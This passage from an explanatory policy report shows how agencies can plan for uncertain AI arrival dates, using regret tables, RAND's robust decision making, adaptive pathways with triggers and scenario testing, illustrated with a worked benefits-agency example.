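Money the funder saves earns a return but may be spent too late to be useful. Under the middle assumption about how hard the problem is, the best spending rate for the rest of the 2020s was about 30% of the fund a year if the median arrival date was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050. The community was spending at most 3% a year at the time.

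These results partly contradict Greenblatt, since moving the median from 2030 to 2040 cuts the best rate by more than half. But in most cases the best schedule did only 5–15% better than spending the fund's investment returns each year. Cook and Corlouer also found that a funder who expects AI soon should save money for late arrival only in some cases, such as when success is unlikely in the near term but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation.

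The official's agency can divide its own staff between early and late arrival, as a whole field can. With the ministry's shares and 20 people working on AI, it could assign about ten to measures that matter if AI arrives by 2030, six to measures for arrival in the following six years and four to measures for later arrival. Each person can specialise in one period, and the agency can move people between periods as the forecasts change. It should be slower to move the four working on late arrival if they are training staff or drafting laws, because they could lose years of progress if interrupted.

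## Plans that do not depend on one forecast

The ministry in the previous section needed probabilities for early, middle and late arrival to split its budget. If its planning committee can't agree on them, with members putting the chance of fast progress anywhere from 10% to 50%, it can still compare plans by how badly each would do in each future. Lempert and colleagues used this approach in their 2003 study of long-term policy. They asked which actions today would hold up across a vast range of futures instead of which future to expect.

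### Waiting, staged preparation or a crash programme

In this invented example, an agency can wait for clearer evidence, prepare in stages or launch a crash programme. The figures are losses in millions of dollars, including both the cost of preparing and the harm from being unprepared:

| Plan | Fast progress | Middle | Slow | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| Staged preparation | 50 | 15 | 10 | 50 |
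| Crash programme | 30 | 35 | 40 | 40 |

The *regret* of a plan is the difference between its result and that of the best plan for the future that occurs. If progress is fast, the best plan is the crash programme, which loses 30. Waiting loses 100, so its regret is 70. These are all the regrets:

| Plan | Fast progress | Middle | Slow | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 25 | 0 | 70 |
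| Staged preparation | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Crash programme | 0 | 20 | 35 | 35 |

An agency that wants to minimise its worst loss should choose the crash programme, which never loses more than 40. One that wants to minimise its maximum regret should choose staged preparation. Neither rule uses probabilities, and they lead to different choices because the crash programme wastes so much if progress is slow.

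The committee can also work out which probabilities would justify each plan. If fast progress has probability *p* and the other two futures are equally likely, the expected losses are

waiting: 100*p* + 22.5(1 − *p*)

staged preparation: 50*p* + 12.5(1 − *p*)

crash programme: 30*p* + 37.5(1 − *p*).

Staged preparation has the lowest expected loss until *p* passes 5/9, or about 56%, when the crash programme becomes better. If middle and slow progress are not equally likely, the switch comes between 50% and 60%. Waiting can be best only if slow progress is more than 83% likely. Staged preparation is therefore the best plan for any chance of fast progress between about 9% and 50%, and every committee member should choose it.

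Real disagreements may be wider. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave rapid progress by 2030 a 14% chance on average. They would favour staged preparation if "rapid" in the survey means the same as "fast" here. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at nearly everything before 2028, could disagree among themselves about which plan to choose.

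### Running a plan through hundreds of futures

Most plans depend on more than the speed of AI progress, and three futures can't cover every combination of conditions. *Robust decision making*, a method from the research organisation RAND, uses a computer to test many more. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved in the decision agree on their goals, the plans to compare and the factors they are unsure about.
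2. Analysts run a model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. The planners decide whether a change that would fix the weakness is worth its cost, and test the revised plan in the same way.

This approach reverses the usual order, in which analysts first predict the future and then look for the best plan. People who disagree about the forecast can still accept the results, because the model only computes what follows from each set of assumptions.

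In 2007 RAND used the method to test the long-range plan of a Southern California water supplier, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency. The plan called for using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but it did not account for climate change. RAND ran it through 200 possible futures up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

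Most of the failures shared three conditions: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking into underground reserves, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water. The plan was in serious trouble only if all three occurred together.

RAND then tested a version that started with the same projects but had managers check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if it grew too large. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which cut the failures to 25. Nearly all the improvement came from being ready to change the plan later. The result assumes that future managers will carry out the checks and act on them.

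The same method helped expose a bad assumption in a debate about terrorism insurance. In 2007 the US Congress was considering whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. If Congress paid them almost anything, the guarantee saved money. Congress renewed it. Lempert and colleagues believe their analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

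The official's benefits agency could use the same method to test its plan to train 200 caseworkers a year. Suppose its analysts run the plan through 500 futures, varying when AI can do casework, whether the law lets AI decide claims without a person's approval, the number of claims, staff turnover and software prices. The plan fails in 180 of them. In 170 of the futures, AI can both do the work before 2031 and legally decide claims alone. The plan fails in 150 of those 170 futures (88%), and these make up 83% of all its failures.

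In this example, a forecast of early arrival isn't enough reason to stop recruiting. The agency should also watch for a change in the law, which is public and usually takes months.

### Testing policies against scenarios

UK departments can test their policies more simply by using GO-Science's five AI scenarios for 2030, which the office encourages them to treat as a common starting point. Each policy team works out what a scenario would mean for its area, how the policy would perform and how it would have to change. Teams can also use the scenarios to plan for shocks and look for early warnings, with help from GO-Science's foresight staff.

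For the benefits agency, this test could reveal a problem that a forecast of AI's abilities would not show. In Slow Burn, the agency still needs its trainees. In Transformation Economy, AI could handle most of the casework, but some of the office workers it displaces would apply for benefits. A plan to cut staff because of automation could therefore fail as claims rise.

GO-Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and that demand for them continues. This suggests officials find the scenarios useful, but it doesn't show that they changed any decisions, because a department can hold a workshop and keep the same policy. The evidence from a Canadian exercise is similarly limited. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a March 2025 meeting in Ottawa where about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered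 futures ranging from a stall in AI progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence. The resulting report urges governments to start preparing for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years, but this is advice rather than a decision by the Canadian government.

The California water agency's case is stronger evidence because the agency had a written plan, a definition of failure and a revised plan that people can compare with the original. A UK department could keep the same kind of record by writing down its policy before the workshop, and afterwards the scenarios in which the policy failed and what the department changed as a result.

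Governments can also start from the actions they might have to take in a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as shutting down a deployed model, and checks each against a wide range of crises, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over AI and a small group using AI to seize power. The aim is to avoid preparing too narrowly, and the paper gives the UK's pandemic planning as an example. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19.

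Only 13 of the 65 abilities have been rated so far, with at most two ratings each, so the results mainly illustrate the method. In most of the rated cases, a government could not use the ability in time unless it had prepared beforehand.

### Adding triggers to a plan

Dutch water planners developed another approach after new climate scenarios forced them to revise their plans. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) recounts that they wanted to depend less on any particular set of scenarios. They began asking what conditions would make a measure stop working. A dyke, for example, may be too low once the sea has risen by a certain amount, whether that happens in 2060 or 2090. The planners could then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions would occur, and new scenarios would change only that estimate.

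*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines this idea with an earlier method for writing plans that change over time. Planners set objectives, write a basic plan and take immediate steps to protect it. They then choose *signposts*, the information they will track, and *triggers*, the developments that will prompt them to reassess or change the plan. When a trigger occurs, they may defend the existing plan, correct part of it, take advantage of an opportunity or rethink the whole plan.

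They also draw a map, like a metro map, showing which measures can follow which. In one illustration, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. One replacement works for only about five more years before planners must switch again, while two others work for the rest of the century in every scenario. A planner who looked only at the first few years might choose the short-lived measure because it was cheap. London's Thames plan, described earlier, also combines immediate steps with options for later.

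The benefits agency's triggers might look like this:

| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether AI can fool the agency's identity checks | AI succeeds in 1% of attempts | Require stronger checks within a month |
| Laws on automated decisions | The government introduces a bill allowing AI to decide claims alone | Halve the next intake of trainees |
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | AI passes a level chosen in advance | Reassess the ten-year plan |

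AI companies already use triggers of this kind in their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them *if-then commitments*. For example, a company might commit to tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that, apart from the cost of the tests, such commitments need not slow development until a model meets the condition.

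Companies have reasons to keep their triggers vague. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that fixed triggers limit managers' freedom to respond to competitors and weaken a company's position in negotiations with regulators. A trigger set too low also causes false alarms, so people take it less seriously, while one set too high lets harm build up unnoticed. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would say in advance how they would respond to specified crises. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger was met and they failed to act.

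Few places run two plans side by side for long enough to compare them, so it is hard to know how well adaptive plans work. Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2013 and used a model of the Rhine delta to illustrate their method. Their 2024 review of 238 papers found that the approach was moving from theory into practice, mostly in climate adaptation. It also found that long-term planning and funding remained a problem, which matters because a trigger in 2035 is of little use if nobody has money to act on it.

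### When a trigger comes too late

A trigger has to leave enough time to respond. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every *D* months, the agency needs *L* months to respond, and its current arrangements will stop working when AI can complete tasks of length *c*, then the trigger should be no higher than

*c* / 2^(*L*/*D*).

Suppose the agency must be ready before AI can complete software tasks that would take a person a month, or about 160 working hours. These are the latest safe triggers:

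| Time needed to respond | If task length doubles every seven months | If it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 15 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 6 months | 88 hours | 57 hours |

METR had measured a task length of about 12 hours by February 2026. If the agency needs 24 months to prepare, it should already have started by December, whether task length doubles every four months or every seven. If it needs only six months, it could wait until autumn 2027 with a seven-month doubling time. But if task length has doubled every four months since February, AI passed the 57-hour trigger in November.

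Fast progress is therefore a serious problem for plans that rely on triggers. The agency can reduce this problem by shortening its response time, for example by agreeing contracts in advance, training staff, drafting laws and reserving money. It also has to notice the trigger quickly. An agency that checks once a year could lose up to 12 months, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

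*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some measures must begin well before they are needed. For example, people may agree to share power more readily while they don't yet know who will control advanced AI, and a plan triggered after they find out would miss that opportunity. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that governments be able to act early, expand their response as needed and adjust it quickly as conditions change.

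### RAND's advice on AI

Sarma and colleagues apply these ideas to AGI. They recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for instead of building a policy around one date. Similarly, military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would have severe consequences, without first agreeing on its probability.

Some investments are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from a different technology. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems and track their progress, and forums for international cooperation. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements in the next few years assume early arrival, while waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes there will be time to react. Officials should state these assumptions and decide what would make them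 reconsider.

The right trigger depends on the kind of policy. Sarma and colleagues base triggers for security policy on AI's abilities, and triggers for policy on jobs and wages mainly on observed effects, as the section on the fast end explained. They also suggest that planners who assume late arrival should revise their plans if either of two things happens: AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close, given the early signs that GO-Science reported in June.

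Yet Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should set off major policies automatically. AI has already passed professional exams, reached top scores on tests designed to stay difficult for years and spread rapidly among consumers, but no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what it means when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict. Sarma and colleagues would instead use the indicators to guide regular reviews.

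This history shows that crossing a threshold isn't enough to make governments act. A review may not be enough either, since it can end with a decision to hold another. The history doesn't show that advance commitments fail, because in most of these cases no government had agreed on a response. The agency could commit to small, reversible steps as soon as AI meets a trigger, such as pausing a lease negotiation, and require a named official to decide on larger ones within a month.

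The indicators also need to be replaced often. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which leading models were still far below experts. By September the best score was 94%, which left almost no room for a trigger based on further improvement.

### Who chooses the futures

Plans that don't require probabilities still depend on someone's choice of futures. Suppose a committee member adds a very fast future to the agency's table, with losses of 300 for waiting, 200 for staged preparation and 100 for the crash programme. Staged preparation now has a maximum regret of 100, and the crash programme has the lowest, at 35. This holds even if the new future has a one-in-a-million chance. Someone therefore still has to judge whether that future is probable enough to include.

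The choice also depends on which plans the agency compares, including those it rejects. For example, the agency could add an emergency shutdown to the comparison across the original three futures, with a loss of 5 if progress is fast, 60 if it is middling and 90 if it is slow. The shutdown's maximum regret is 85, so the agency won't choose it. But its low loss in the fast future raises the regret of staged preparation there from 20 to 45. The crash programme now has the smallest maximum regret, even though none of the original losses has changed.

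Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds gives every future equal weight, so it doesn't avoid the problem. Mengesha and colleagues mention a set of 15 American emergency scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, which led to a list of abilities that favoured counterterrorism. They try to avoid this bias by including every combination of a few chosen factors. But when several scenarios fit the same combination, they pick a more severe one, and most of their scenarios resemble GO-Science's Take-Off more than its Slow Burn.

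The committee can ask how likely the very fast future would have to be to change the plan. If the other three futures are equally likely, staged preparation loses $10 million less than the crash programme on average in those futures, but $100 million more in the very fast one. The crash programme therefore has the lower expected loss only if the probability of the very fast future is above about 9%. The members still have to judge that probability, but they only need to agree on whether it is above or below the threshold.

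### Can a robust plan be too timid?

A plan that does reasonably well in every future may not do enough in the most dangerous one. Building expertise and holding international meetings are useful on almost any timeline, and few people will object to them, but they may not stop a disaster. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, coordinating government institutions ranked near the top among measures that would help without causing serious harm. But when the researchers counted only measures that could stop a crisis, coordination qualified in 4% of scenarios, while restricting a deployed AI system qualified in 32%.

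A government that chooses only broadly useful measures could end up with well-informed officials who have no power to shut anything down. To avoid this, it can set a limit on how much harm it will accept in any future it takes seriously. In the agency's original table, staged preparation loses $50 million when progress is fast. If a loss above $45 million would leave the agency unable to pay claimants, staged preparation is unacceptable and only the crash programme stays within the limit. The robust choice is then also the boldest, and it is the most wasteful if progress is slow.

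### What better forecasts are still worth

Even a perfect forecast is worth no more than the losses it would help the agency avoid. In the original example, with middle and slow progress equally likely, that is the expected regret of the best plan. While staged preparation is best, this equals

20*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*).

With a 14% chance of fast progress, knowing the future would save the agency about $5 million on average. The saving rises to about $12 million at a 5/9 chance, where staged preparation and the crash programme are equally good, then shrinks as fast progress becomes more certain. A forecast that raises the chance from 14% to 30% has no value for this decision, because staged preparation is still the best plan, but one that raises it from 50% to 65% makes the crash programme the best plan.

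Adaptive plans also need good short-term forecasts. In the trigger example, an agency that needs 24 months to respond should start when task length reaches 15 hours if it doubles every seven months, but at 2.5 hours if it doubles every four. A better estimate of that rate could help the agency more than another survey about the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues add that better tests help planners tell real progress from misleading scores.

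They also want forecasters to estimate how different policies would change the outcome, because officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether their actions would make it more or less likely. The agency could ask security experts how much damage an AI-assisted attack on its records would do with its current defences, and how much it would do if the agency spent $5 million improving them this year. The answers would give it better figures for the losses in its table, and it needs those figures whether or not its committee ever agrees on a timeline.
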